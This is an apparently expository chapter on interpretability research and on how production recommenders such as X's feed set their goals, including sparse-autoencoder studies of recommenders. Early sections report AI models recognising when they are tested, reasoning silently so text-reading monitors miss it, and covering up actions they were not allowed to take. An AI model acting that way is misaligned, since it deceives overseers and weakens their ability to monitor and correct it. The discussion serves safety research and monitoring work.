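In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. Progress across the field, including their own, had disappointed them. By their account, they spent months in 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody could say what a smaller error allowed researchers to do. They learned more once they tried dictionaries on practical tasks, where the results were mostly poor.

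They also think complete reverse-engineering is getting harder. Agents now take many steps and call outside tools, so their behaviour depends on far more than one pass through the network. Components also compensate for one another, as described earlier, which makes experimental results harder to interpret. Meanwhile, models have begun to show behaviour that matters directly for safety, such as recognising when they are being tested, so researchers can now study these problems in real systems.

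Under the new approach, a project starts from a long-term aim and a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that indicates progress towards that aim. For example, the aim might be to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, and the proxy task to suppress a current model's awareness that it is being tested. The team tries prompting, probes and steering first, and turns to more complicated methods only when these fail. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for a task that would confirm what they have found.

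A proxy task can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss real strategic deception.

The team continued some work on dictionaries and released Gemma Scope 2 in the same month as the announcement. Nanda and colleagues say that dictionaries are useful but did not justify the effort the field was putting into them.

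### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later Anthropic, whose team had been the best-known advocate of complete understanding, also announced a change of direction. According to Lindsey, its current work includes monitoring misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words, finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic research on how models think and generalise.

The first of these has become urgent because written reasoning is a less reliable guide than it was. Companies have relied heavily on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has reported a similar trend, finding GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the thinking happens inside the network, a monitor that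 reads only text will miss more of it.

The second direction is to explain real incidents, including models' attempts to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Explaining a single incident doesn't require a full account of the network.

Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider these methods reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That fits the evidence on natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 got most details about the input text wrong. An error-prone monitor can still be worth having if it sometimes catches what other monitors miss and someone checks its alarms, but its output would be a poor reason to release a model that had failed other tests.

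The two teams have moved in the same direction for partly different reasons. Google DeepMind's decision followed failed tests of a particular technique, while Lindsey puts more weight on the immediate needs of safety work. Neither statement shows that complete understanding is impossible. Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule it out and are not asking everyone to stop trying.

### The case for continuing the ambitious programme

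The most common objection to the pragmatic turn is that major discoveries rarely start with a plan for using them. A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both can be right, and the history of science doesn't settle how many interpretability researchers should pursue major discoveries and how many should work on small improvements.

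*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that reviewers compare interpretability methods with black-box methods that don't have the same overhead. A field that keeps only the work that wins these comparisons will select for good scores, even where the work explains nothing. The paper's example is natural language autoencoders, because nobody can trace their descriptions back to a particular part of the activation. Nanda and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that a proxy task can test understanding directly, for example by asking researchers to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour.

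There is also some evidence that studying how networks work has unplanned practical benefits. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several improvements that followed from such work. For example, Zeiler and Fergus used their visualisations of an image network to design a better one. The discovery of induction heads, components that help a language model continue patterns it has already seen, later led to better designs for a different kind of language model. These advances improved the networks themselves, so they are only indirect evidence about safety.

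Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 dictionaries, defends the ambitious approach in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He thinks understanding mechanisms matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example that a model is well behaved or that it is only pretending to be. He compares understanding the mechanism to using a debugger on a program instead of printing a few values and guessing.

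Gao and colleagues took a different approach in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025). They trained small language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it. The circuits for tasks like this were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar performance, and small enough to follow by hand. This approach avoids reconstruction error because the readable network is the model itself. However, the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and Nanda and colleagues see no sign that models built to be interpretable will become efficient enough to compete with the largest ones.

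Cammarata's work on neurons is another reason to continue. If most neurons in ordinary large models are readable, researchers can study those models directly, without the dictionaries whose errors and costs discouraged Google DeepMind. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire in 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. Even with readable neurons, researchers would still have to explain how very large numbers of them combine, which nobody has done for a large model.

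*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* suggests that both approaches are incomplete and proposes a way to combine them. In its method, the predictive concept decoder, one network turns a model's activations into a short list of active concepts, and a second uses only that list to answer questions about the model's behaviour. Training rewards correct answers, so the concepts have to be useful for prediction as well as few in number. This gives a dictionary the practical test that Google DeepMind's team found missing in 2024. However, the second network could still answer correctly for reasons that have little to do with how the model works.

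## How production recommenders are built and where their goals are set

Researchers developed most of the methods above on language models, where one network produces the text that a user reads. A feed comes from several networks and many hand-written rules, which together determine the order of the posts. X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its default feed, For You, so outsiders can follow a request through such a system in unusual detail.

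### From millions of posts to one feed

X assembles the feed again each time a user requests it. The notes that X (2026) published with its code in May describe the main steps, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report, adds details from a larger release in August:

1. Load the user's recent activity and the list of accounts they follow.
2. Collect candidates. A store called Thunder supplies recent posts from followed accounts, and a retrieval model called Phoenix searches other people's posts for likely matches.
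3. Discard duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts or with words that the user has blocked or muted.
4. Predict how the user would respond to each remaining post. A second Phoenix model, the ranking model, gives separate probabilities for a like, a reply, a block, a report and other actions.
5. Combine the probabilities into one score, adjust it for variety, and keep the highest-scoring posts.
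6. Remove posts that safety systems have labelled as spam, gore and so on, and place the advertisements.

The early steps exist because running the ranking model on every item would take too much computation. In 2023 Twitter's engineers wrote in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* that their system picked about 1,500 candidates from hundreds of millions of posts, finished in under 1.5 seconds on average, and ran about 5 billion times a day. A ranking model that took a thousandth of a second per post would need more than a day to score 100 million posts for one user.

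### Retrieval with two towers

Phoenix retrieval is a two-tower model. One network, the user tower, turns the user's history into an embedding, and another turns each post into an embedding of the same length. The dot product of the two measures how well they match. In the small film recommender, the user's embedding was (0.8, −0.5), the horror film's was (1.2, 0.4) and the comedy's was (−0.6, 0.9). A two-tower model would skip the hidden layer and compare them directly:

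horror film: 0.8 × 1.2 + (−0.5) × 0.4 = 0.76

comedy: 0.8 × (−0.6) + (−0.5) × 0.9 = −0.93

An item's embedding doesn't depend on the user, so the platform can compute every item's embedding in advance and quickly search for the largest dot products with the user's embedding. However, this limits the comparison between user and item to a single dot product. A ranking model processes the user's history and the item together, so it can capture more complicated relationships, but it needs far more computation for each item.

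Embeddings also take a lot of memory. A table with 256 numbers for each of 500 million accounts, at two bytes per number, takes 256 gigabytes, and a platform also needs embeddings for its posts or videos. X's May release included a small demonstration version of Phoenix with embeddings of 256 numbers and only two transformer layers. The archive is about 3 gigabytes. Layers of that size have a few million weights, which take up several megabytes, so nearly all of the archive is presumably embeddings.

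X looks up its embeddings by hashing: a fixed formula assigns each identifier to a row of the table. Several identifiers can share a row, so the table can have fewer rows than there are identifiers. X uses more than one formula, so two posts that share a row under one formula will rarely share a row under all of them. Sharing complicates interpretation because a formula may assign several unrelated posts or accounts to the same row, regardless of what the network has learned.

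### What the ranking model predicts

The ranking model is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and X adapted it from the open version of Grok-1. X states in its notes that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature". In recommender engineering, a feature usually means an input that an engineer supplies, such as the number of likes a post received in the past hour, so X is not referring to features in the interpretability sense. Instead of these inputs, the model uses the user's history of likes, replies and shares.

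The May notes list 15 predicted actions. Four of them are negative: choosing "not interested", blocking the author, muting the author and reporting the post.

The ranking model processes many candidate posts at once, but X blocks attention between them, so each prediction depends only on the user and one post. X can therefore store a prediction and reuse it. The predictions also stay the same if ten of the candidates cover the same football match, so any preference for a varied feed has to come from another part of the system.

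### The serving formula

The network's probabilities don't yet give an order, because one post may be likelier to get a like and another likelier to get a reply. The serving formula settles this with a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is a weight that the company chooses. Suppose post A has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, while post B has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a reply.

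| Weight on likes | Weight on replies | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.07 | A |
| 1 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.34 | B |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.17 | B |

The order switches when a reply counts for more than three likes. All three rows use the same network, so every neuron, direction and latent that a researcher might find in it is also the same.

The order depends only on the ratio between the weights, so it is the same in the last two rows. The last row uses the weights that X published for likes and replies in August 2026.

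The formula does affect the network over time, because the company trains the next version of the network on records of how people responded to posts. People can respond only to posts they see, so a feed that favours replies produces different records from one that favours likes.

### Rules for variety, advertising and safety

X then applies rules that change the scores and the order. According to Antipov, it multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. This can affect the order as much as the weights do. With weights of 1 and 5, post A scores 0.15 and post B scores 0.19, but if the user doesn't follow the account that posted B, its score falls to about 0.14 and A ranks first.

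The system also lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, using a factor that decays at a rate of 0.5 and stops at 0.25. A component called VMRanker then rearranges the feed so that neighbouring posts are less alike, which lowers the total score somewhat. Another rule helps small accounts. In August it moved some posts less than a day old, by authors with at most 1,000 followers, up towards roughly the 15th or 16th position, though some of the settings varied by experimental group.

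Safety rules work by labeling posts. Some labels, such as those for certain kinds of spam or sexual content, leave a post visible to the author's followers but stop X from recommending it to other users. The author may notice only that new readers have stopped arriving. X's May notes describe a module that decides where ads go in the feed and tracks sensitive posts nearby.

These rules serve company aims, such as giving new authors an audience or protecting advertisers, and most of them operate outside the ranking model. Some safety labels, however, come from other neural networks that X runs to classify the content of posts.

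### What X has published about its weights

Twitter first released part of its recommendation code in 2023. According to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a personal website, a like then had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author engaged with 75. The site attributes the higher weights for replies to the business model, since conversations keep people on the platform and give it more chances to show ads. This is plausible, but the weights alone don't establish it.

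The May 2026 notes gave the formula's form but not its weights. On 13 August X published the weights it was using, along with its filters and the code for training and running Phoenix. The release made the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X has kept updating the code, and *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an early December thread by an X user called Mick, compares later releases with the August one. Mick reads the code with the help of Claude, and nobody has confirmed his readings. The table combines his figures with Antipov's.

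| Predicted action | Weight, August | Weight, December | In likes, August | In likes, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 | 1 | 1 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 | 10 | 7.1 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 | 40 | 28.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 | −86.4 | −78.7 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 | −62.4 | −44.1 |
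| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 | −117.6 | −83.1 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 | −468 | −330.5 |

The last two columns divide each weight by the weight of a like, because a change in one weight is hard to interpret without all the others. Mick reports that "not interested" now penalizes a post more, and its raw weight did grow by 29%. But the weight of a like grew faster, so the penalty shrank relative to a like, although it grew relative to a copied link.

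Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will act, and the number of likes or reports a post has already received isn't part of the sum. Many readers concluded from the figure of 468 that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a comment to the code the next day to correct this. Antipov puts the average probability of a report at less than a thousandth of that of a like. At those averages, the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

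*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the release, makes the same correction and cites a general reason from the code: the weights also account for how common each action is. A rare action needs a large weight to affect the score much. This undercuts some press coverage, such as *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026), which describes the system as focused mainly on driving shares because a copied link has 40 times the weight of a like. If people like posts 40 times as often as they copy links, the two terms contribute equally on average. To find out what the formula rewards in practice, a researcher would need the weights, the typical predictions, and how much those predictions differ between posts.

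Small differences in the negative predictions can still change the order. With the August weights, posts A and B score 0.10 and 0.17. If B also had a 0.002 chance of a "not interested", its score would fall to 0.08 and A would rank above B.

Some predictions have no effect on the ranking. Mick found that the December formula gives a weight of 0 to the prediction of whether the user will finish a video, and he also lists bookmarks at 0. A network can therefore contain everything needed to predict an outcome that does not affect the ranking. Mick also describes labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to the explanations in X's code, the ranking does not count the corresponding predictions for a post with such a label.

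### What the published code leaves out

Mick could not confirm that X has turned on that last rule, because the final switch is missing from the public code. He thinks it probably is on, since X has no other obvious reason to look up the labels of 200 posts for each feed.

A broader doubt is whether X runs the code it published. Several readers in the Slashdot discussion pointed out that nobody outside the company can check this. One expected the general code to be genuine, but not the settings that X can adjust on the live system. Sol Messing had earlier considered the same question about the 2023 release in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, which New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics republished. He found no sign that the code was inauthentic, but called it "highly redacted" and incomplete.

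Weights also go out of date because platforms adjust them often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted this in 2023, when Twitter had already changed the published file once. The weight for "not interested" took five different values between August and December 2026.

Even complete, current code would not contain what the network has learned. X gave outsiders who want to experiment artificial data and reduced configurations instead of its users' records. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers an earlier transformer-based release less transparent than it looks. In his view, older versions contained explicit rules and measurements that showed a preference for Elon Musk's posts. In a trained transformer, a similar preference could be in the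 weights, where reading the code would not reveal it.

In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X said its aim is to let people judge for themselves "whether the system is fair". X also gave some unnamed researchers access before the August release, according to Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*. For questions about the formula and the filters, the release is a great improvement on having no code. Facebook's weights, for comparison, became public through leaked documents. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that, starting in 2017, Facebook had counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes.

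### Predicting the next item

A newer family of recommenders processes a user's history the way a language model processes text. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues at Meta, 2024) introduced one such design, the hierarchical sequential transduction unit (HSTU). For ranking, the model reads one long sequence that alternates between items and the user's actions, such as video 1, liked, video 2, skipped. The platform appends a candidate item, and the model predicts the user's action on it. For retrieval, the model predicts the next item. The largest version had 1.5 trillion parameters, and Meta had already deployed the design in several parts of a platform with billions of users.

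HSTU changes how the predictions are made, but the network still outputs probabilities of actions, and the company still has to decide how much each action should count in the ranking. X's Phoenix ranker is similar in this respect.

Other designs write out the recommendation itself, one token at a time. A platform has far too many items to give each its own token, so these designs use semantic IDs, short codes that each stand for one item. Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HoloRec*, describe the usual way to produce one, residual quantization:

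1. Start with an embedding of the item's content.
2. Find the nearest vector in a learned list, called a codebook, and write down its number.
3. Subtract that vector from the embedding.
4. Repeat with the remainder and the next codebook.

If the first codebook contains (1, 0) and (−1, 1), the horror film's embedding, (1.2, 0.4), is nearer the first entry. Subtracting that entry leaves (0.2, 0.4). If the second codebook contains (0.3, −0.4) and (0.2, 0.5), this remainder is nearer the second entry, so the film's semantic ID is 1-2. The comedy, at (−0.6, 0.9), becomes 2-1. Adding the chosen vectors approximates the original embedding, much as in a sparse autoencoder, except that every item uses exactly one vector from each codebook, without scaling it.

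Items with similar content tend to share the first number, so what the model learns about one item can carry over to others, including new items. The codes are also compact. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, uses three levels of 8,192 entries, which adds 24,576 tokens to the vocabulary and allows about 550 billion different codes.

Kuaishou's generative recommender, OneRec, replaces separate retrieval and ranking stages with a single model that generates these codes. The company reported in 2025 that OneRec handled about a quarter of the requests in its main app and that app's lighter version. *OneRec-Think* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor with 8 billion parameters, built on the open language model Qwen. This model writes out its reasoning about the user before it generates an item's code. Kuaishou retrains it every day on about 20 billion tokens, using 80 graphics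 processors.

Writing out reasoning takes too long for a live request, so the large model prepares the reasoning and the first two tokens of the code in advance. A faster OneRec model adds the last token when the user opens the app.

The model's reasoning may have little to do with how the network selects an item, because the model was trained on justifications written after the choice was known. To create these examples, Liu and colleagues gave the model the item that a user had chosen, along with related items from the user's history, and had it explain the choice. They then trained it to write such explanations from the history alone.

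### When a reward replaces the formula

A model that generates items directly doesn't need a serving formula to choose between two posts, so its preference has to come from training.

The simplest training objective is to predict the item the user chose next. As with Arviv and colleagues' film recommenders, the goal then depends on what counts as a choice, such as opening a video or watching it to the end.

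Liu and colleagues add reinforcement learning. After each passage of reasoning, the model produces several candidate codes, and the reward is the number of positions in which the best candidate matches the code of the item the user chose. If the correct code is 12-407-33 and the best candidate is 12-407-9, the reward is 2. This gives partial credit for close candidates, but the target is still the user's next choice, and the reward contains no weights for likes, replies or time spent.

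An earlier version of OneRec moves more of the goal into the network. *OneRec Technical Report* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate network that combines predictions of several kinds of engagement into one preference score for each video. Reinforcement learning then trains the generator to make high-scoring videos more likely. Suppose the reward for posts A and B were the second formula in the table above, with weights of 1 and 10. Training would push the generator towards B, and afterwards it could produce B without calculating the chance of a like or a reply. To restore A's lead, the company would have to change the reward and train again, or add a rule that overrides the result, rather than edit a weight in the live system.

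In this design, engineers still write the training procedure and choose what the preference score predicts, so the goal can be read there. But they no longer set the trade-off between likes and replies as two numbers, because the scoring network learns how to combine them. An outsider with only the finished generator would have neither the reward nor the scoring network. Inspecting the generator's internals would reveal more about the goal than inspecting the network at X, where the weights on actions such as likes and replies remain in a separate file.

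Companies also set goals when they decide which version to keep. Kuaishou tested OneRec-Think for a week on 1.29% of its traffic. Time spent in the app, the main measure, rose by 0.159%, while forwarding rose by 0.758% and likes by only 0.019%. Liu and colleagues note that the industry considers a gain of 0.1% substantial. The model's reward doesn't include time in the app, but if a company keeps only the versions that increase it, many rounds of testing will shape the recommender to increase it too.

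## What has been found inside recommendation models

Since 2024, several groups have trained sparse autoencoders on recommenders and found latents for genres, decades, film series, musicians and popularity. Nearly all of these recommenders were small models that the researchers trained themselves on public data. Each corresponds to a single network in a system like X's, but lacks the serving formula and safety rules that surround such a network.

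### Splitting a score into named parts

In a two-tower model, a recommendation depends on how well two embeddings match. Suppose a user has the embedding (1, 2), and a dictionary for films has two latents, "horror" with the direction (1, 0) and "popular" with the direction (0, 1). One film consists of 3 parts horror and 0.5 parts popular, so its embedding is (3, 0.5). Its score is the dot product of the two embeddings, which the dictionary splits into named contributions:

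| Latent | Strength in the film | User's embedding along this direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Popular | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | | 4 |

Horror supplies three quarters of the score, although this user's embedding gives popularity twice as much weight. Leaving constants aside, the general form is:

score = z₁(u · d₁) + z₂(u · d₂) + … + zₘ(u · dₘ) + u · r

Here u is the user's embedding, each z is a latent's strength in the item, each d is that latent's direction, and r is the part of the item's embedding that the dictionary fails to rebuild. An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns to make r short. But the effect on the score depends on how far r points along the user's embedding, so errors of similar size can have very different effects:

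| Rebuilt film | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.25 | 3 |
| (2.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| (3.4, 0.3) | 0.20 | 4 |

If another film scores 3.7, the first two versions fall below it and the third stays above it. Arviv and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changes in the recommender's predictions:

loss = α‖e − ẽ‖² + β × average of (ŷ − ỹ)² + sparsity penalty

Here e is a user or item embedding and ẽ is its rebuilt version. The recommender predicts the affinity ŷ between a user and an item from the original embeddings, and ỹ from the rebuilt ones. The average covers a random sample of user–item pairs, and α and β set how much each kind of error counts. With the raw scores above, the second term is 1 for the film rebuilt as (3, 0) and 0 for the one rebuilt as (3.4, 0.3). Training keeps the recommender's weights fixed but passes the error back through them to the autoencoder.

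Raising β made the rebuilt top-30 lists more like the originals, with diminishing returns. At high values of β, the code became less sparse and the items that most activated each latent had less in common, which made the latents harder to interpret.

The exact split also requires the score to be a dot product. One of the two recommenders that Arviv and colleagues studied passes both embeddings through hidden layers, so the effect of the "horror" latent can depend on everything else about the user and the film. To measure that effect, a researcher has to change the latent and rerun the model.

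### Genres, eras and popularity

Arviv and colleagues used a dictionary of 22 latents for MovieLens, where the embeddings had 20 dimensions, and one of 70 latents for Last.FM, a record of music listening, where the embeddings had 100. The Last.FM dictionary had fewer latents than the embeddings had dimensions, so it could not have had a latent for every feature if the recommender stored features in superposition.

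GPT-4.5 suggested a label for each latent from the items that activated it most, and the researchers checked the labels against genre tags. Some labels fitted nearly all of the top 50 items. In the dot-product recommender, all of the top 50 films for the comedy latent were comedies, and 94% of those for another latent were action films from the 1990s. Other labels fitted only the strongest items. The top ten artists for a country music latent were all country artists, but only 56% of the top 50 were, and only 40% in the other recommender.

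Each recommender also had a popularity latent. In the dot-product model on MovieLens, the 50 films with the highest values for this latent were on average among the most popular 6%. The latent tracks how people behave towards films rather than the films' content, so it would be hard to find from content alone.

Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, used a stricter test that covers weak activations as well as strong ones. They trained three-layer transformers, with activations of 64 numbers, to predict the next film or song in a user's history. For each genre, they found the latent whose activation correlated best with the genre label. On MovieLens the average correlation was 0.438, compared with 0.20 for the best single neurons in the original layer. The correlations for individual genres ranged from 0.29 for crime to 0.71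 for horror. A correlation of 0.438 means the latent accounts for about 19% of the variation in the label.

Some latents matched categories that were not on the genre list. One was active on the *Star Wars* series, another on films in languages other than English, and a third on Japanese anime but mostly not on other animated films. The recommender was never given titles, genres or languages, so it must have learned these patterns from viewing histories.

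To check how much the dictionary had lost, the researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measured its ranking quality with NDCG@10. In this test, each list has one correct answer, the item the user actually chose next, and the score for that list is:

NDCG@10 = 1 / log₂(position + 1)

The score is 1 if the correct item comes first, 0.5 if it comes third, and 0 if it is not in the top ten.

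| Active latents on average | Explained variance | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.100 |
| 102 | 0.96 | 0.098 |
| 29 | 0.85 | 0.095 |
| 9 | 0.68 | 0.087 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.058 |

Klenitskiy and colleagues chose the version with 102 active latents for their main results because its latents matched genres best. It keeps almost all of the ranking quality, but the original layer has only 64 numbers. A person explaining one recommendation would therefore have more quantities to go through, though they would be easier to name. The version with nine active latents leaves far fewer to go through but loses 13% of the ranking quality.

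The researchers also trained linear probes on genre labels. As with language models, the probes detected these known concepts better than the latents did, with an average correlation of about 0.7. Steering with the probes worked about as well as steering with the latents.

### How many latents have reliable labels

*Interpret the Internal States of Recommendation Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the earliest of these studies and covered the widest range of models. Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries on four recommenders with embeddings of 64 numbers, using data on groceries, films and music. Each dictionary had 1,024 latents, of which eight were active at a time. A small language model wrote a label for each latent and then used the label to predict which of ten new cases activated it.

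Between 57 and 265 latents per dictionary passed by getting at least eight of the ten right. Ten cases make a weak test, because random guessing would get at least eight right about 5% of the time, or for roughly 55 latents in 1,000. The lowest count is therefore close to what chance would give, while the highest is far above it. Three human experts rated 100 of the high-scoring labels, giving them an average relevance of 3.9 out of 4, which suggests that most passing labels fit the strongest items.

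The dictionaries produced many more usable labels than the original 64 dimensions, of which between 2 and 11 got one. But the dictionaries also had up to 16 times as many units. In three of the twelve comparisons, a slightly larger share of the original dimensions than of the dictionary units got usable labels.

With the rebuilt embeddings, NDCG@10 fell by 0–7% on MovieLens, 4–12% on groceries and 21–24% on music. Ranking quality on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to how well a dictionary will preserve another recommender's behaviour.

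How well a sparse autoencoder preserves ranking quality also depends on the recommender's design. In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) trained 288 sparse autoencoders on data about films and songs. They used two kinds of recommender that compress a user's history into an embedding and then expand it into scores for every item. For ELSA, which compares the angles between embeddings, 32 active latents preserved 94% of the ranking quality. Training the autoencoder to match angles instead of distances raised this to 97%. The same change greatly reduced ranking quality for the other recommender, MultVAE, which does not compare embeddings by angle.

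Spišák and colleagues labelled the latents with tags that MovieLens users had written. They combined how often users gave each film a tag with how strongly the film activated each latent. Tags for people and series, such as "Quentin Tarantino" and "James Bond", were concentrated in a few latents, while "boring" was spread over many. This may be because users disagree about which films are boring, so there may be no single pattern for a latent to represent.

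### A test with known answers

As with language models, nobody has a correct list of features to check these dictionaries against. In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues at Amazon (2026) therefore created 100,000 artificial users whose traits they chose themselves. They defined 75 kinds of shopper, such as dog lovers and new parents, and gave each user a mixture of two to six. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 write matching purchase histories and trained a transformer recommender on them.

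The sparse autoencoder found close matches for the directions of 73 of the 75 types. It was less accurate at measuring how much of each type a user had. Its readings had an average similarity of 0.58 to the true mixtures, compared with 0.78 for the best possible linear reading. In a simpler version of the test, individual latents matched the types poorly until the researchers merged near-duplicates, because the dictionary had split many types into several latents.

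Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries can score nearly as well as trained ones. In this experiment, the trained dictionary was clearly better, except when the embeddings had very few dimensions compared with the number of latents. But the artificial users were built as mixtures of a few types. The experiment therefore shows that a dictionary can find such types if they exist, but does not show that real shoppers are mixtures of them.

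The researchers tested whether the labels could help find particular kinds of people, using the purchases of 5,027 real US consumers, some of whom had reported becoming parents or moving house. A language model chose the latents whose labels fitted a description such as "new parent", and the researchers ranked the users by those latents. The top of the list contained 5.3 times as many matching users as a random selection. Ranking users by the text of their purchases gave 2.1 times as many, and independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, gave 4.8 times as many. On MovieLens, the sparse autoencoder ranked users no better than a clustering method did, though it left fewer matching users without a score.

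### Changing what people are shown

Several teams have changed latents to test whether the recommender uses them, and popularity is one of the more thoroughly tested cases.

Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, built pairs of artificial users for a transformer recommender. One user in each pair had a history of randomly chosen popular items and the other a history of unpopular ones, with the same number of items. For each latent, they divided the difference between its average activations by the typical spread:

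d = (average for popular − average for unpopular) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two groups. If a latent averages 3 for the popular histories and 1 for the unpopular ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in both, d is 1. Switching off latents with d above 1 made the recommender spread its recommendations more evenly over the catalogue, and switching off latents with d below −1 made the spread less even. Opposite effects are better evidence than a single change, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce both.

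The researchers then lowered the popular latents and raised the unpopular ones in proportion to d. As a control, they added random noise to the latents.

| MovieLens 1M | NDCG@10 | Recommendations from unpopular items | Gini index (lower is more even) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.117 | 49% | 0.749 |
| Steered | 0.111 | 62% | 0.668 |
| Random noise | 0.111 | 55% | 0.739 |

Noise and steering reduced ranking quality by about the same amount, but steering had a much larger effect on popularity. The name "popularity" may still be too simple, because popular and unpopular films also differ in age, language and genre, and the artificial histories do not separate these from popularity itself. Matching the films on age and genre first would be a useful check.

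Of the studies that labelled latents, *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026) has the largest catalogue. It used data on 182,207 products and about 1.09 million users of Amazon Fashion, and trained the recommender on 40% of those users. It split item embeddings of 20 numbers into 50 latents. Changing a group of latents for women's products shifted the balance between men's and women's items in the recommendations, while most of each list stayed the same. However, the score used to choose the dictionaries compares the embeddings of a latent's top items in the same recommender, so a latent can score well even if a person would see no connection between those items.

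Steering can also be gradual. Klenitskiy and colleagues found that setting a science fiction latent to a moderate value mixed new science fiction films into a user's list, while an extreme value filled the list with them. Within the moderate range, ranking quality usually fell by less than 10%. Spišák and colleagues got similar results with ELSA. Boosting the latents that best represented each tag did not steer MultVAE at all, however, because many tags had the same best latent.

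### Work closest to industry

Some recommenders can be trained to have readable embeddings from the start. In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, Vančura, Spišák and colleagues (2026) changed the training of ELSA, a retrieval model widely used in industry. Each item starts with an embedding of 4,096 numbers, and training gradually sets all but a few to zero. On a dataset of 10,000 books, the sparse version ranked items as well as the original with less than a tenth of the storage. With about a hundredth of the storage, ranking quality fell by 2.5%. Adding a sparse autoencoder to a finished ELSA model gave clearly worse rankings at the same embedding sizes.

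The recommender itself uses the sparse numbers, so there is no reconstruction error. Each score is an exact sum over dimensions. If a user has read two books with values of 0.6 and 0.5 on a dimension for detective fiction, that dimension adds (0.6 + 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.44 to the score of a third book with a value of 0.4. The researchers grouped books by their strongest dimension and its sign, and a language model gave the groups names such as "Children's Classics". They call their check of these names qualitative, and it covers only the book data. ELSA has no hidden layers between its embeddings and its scores, so the approach may not work for the transformers that now rank many feeds.

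Luo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Vocabulary Is Already Here*, used readable features from a language model instead. They ran product descriptions through GPT-2 and a public dictionary of 24,576 labelled latents. They gave each product a code, similar to the semantic IDs described earlier, made up of a short list of latents chosen for being strong in that product and rare in the catalogue. They trained a new recommender to predict the code of the next product. This recommender had the best result in nine of twelve comparisons on beauty, sports and toy products from Amazon.

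The labels let researchers compare two recommendations part by part. In one example, a box of LEGO bricks scored 0.29 points higher than construction accessories from another toy brand. One pair of latents, including one for LEGO, added to this lead, and another pair reduced it. The researchers also raised a latent for ammunition in the histories of 332 users. The share of recommended products with that latent in their code rose by 1.4 percentage points more than after control edits, so changing the latent affects recommendations, but only slightly.

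These latents describe how GPT-2 represents a product's text. The recommender learns from people's purchases which latents tend to follow which others, and the labels do not explain what happens in the recommender's hidden layers.

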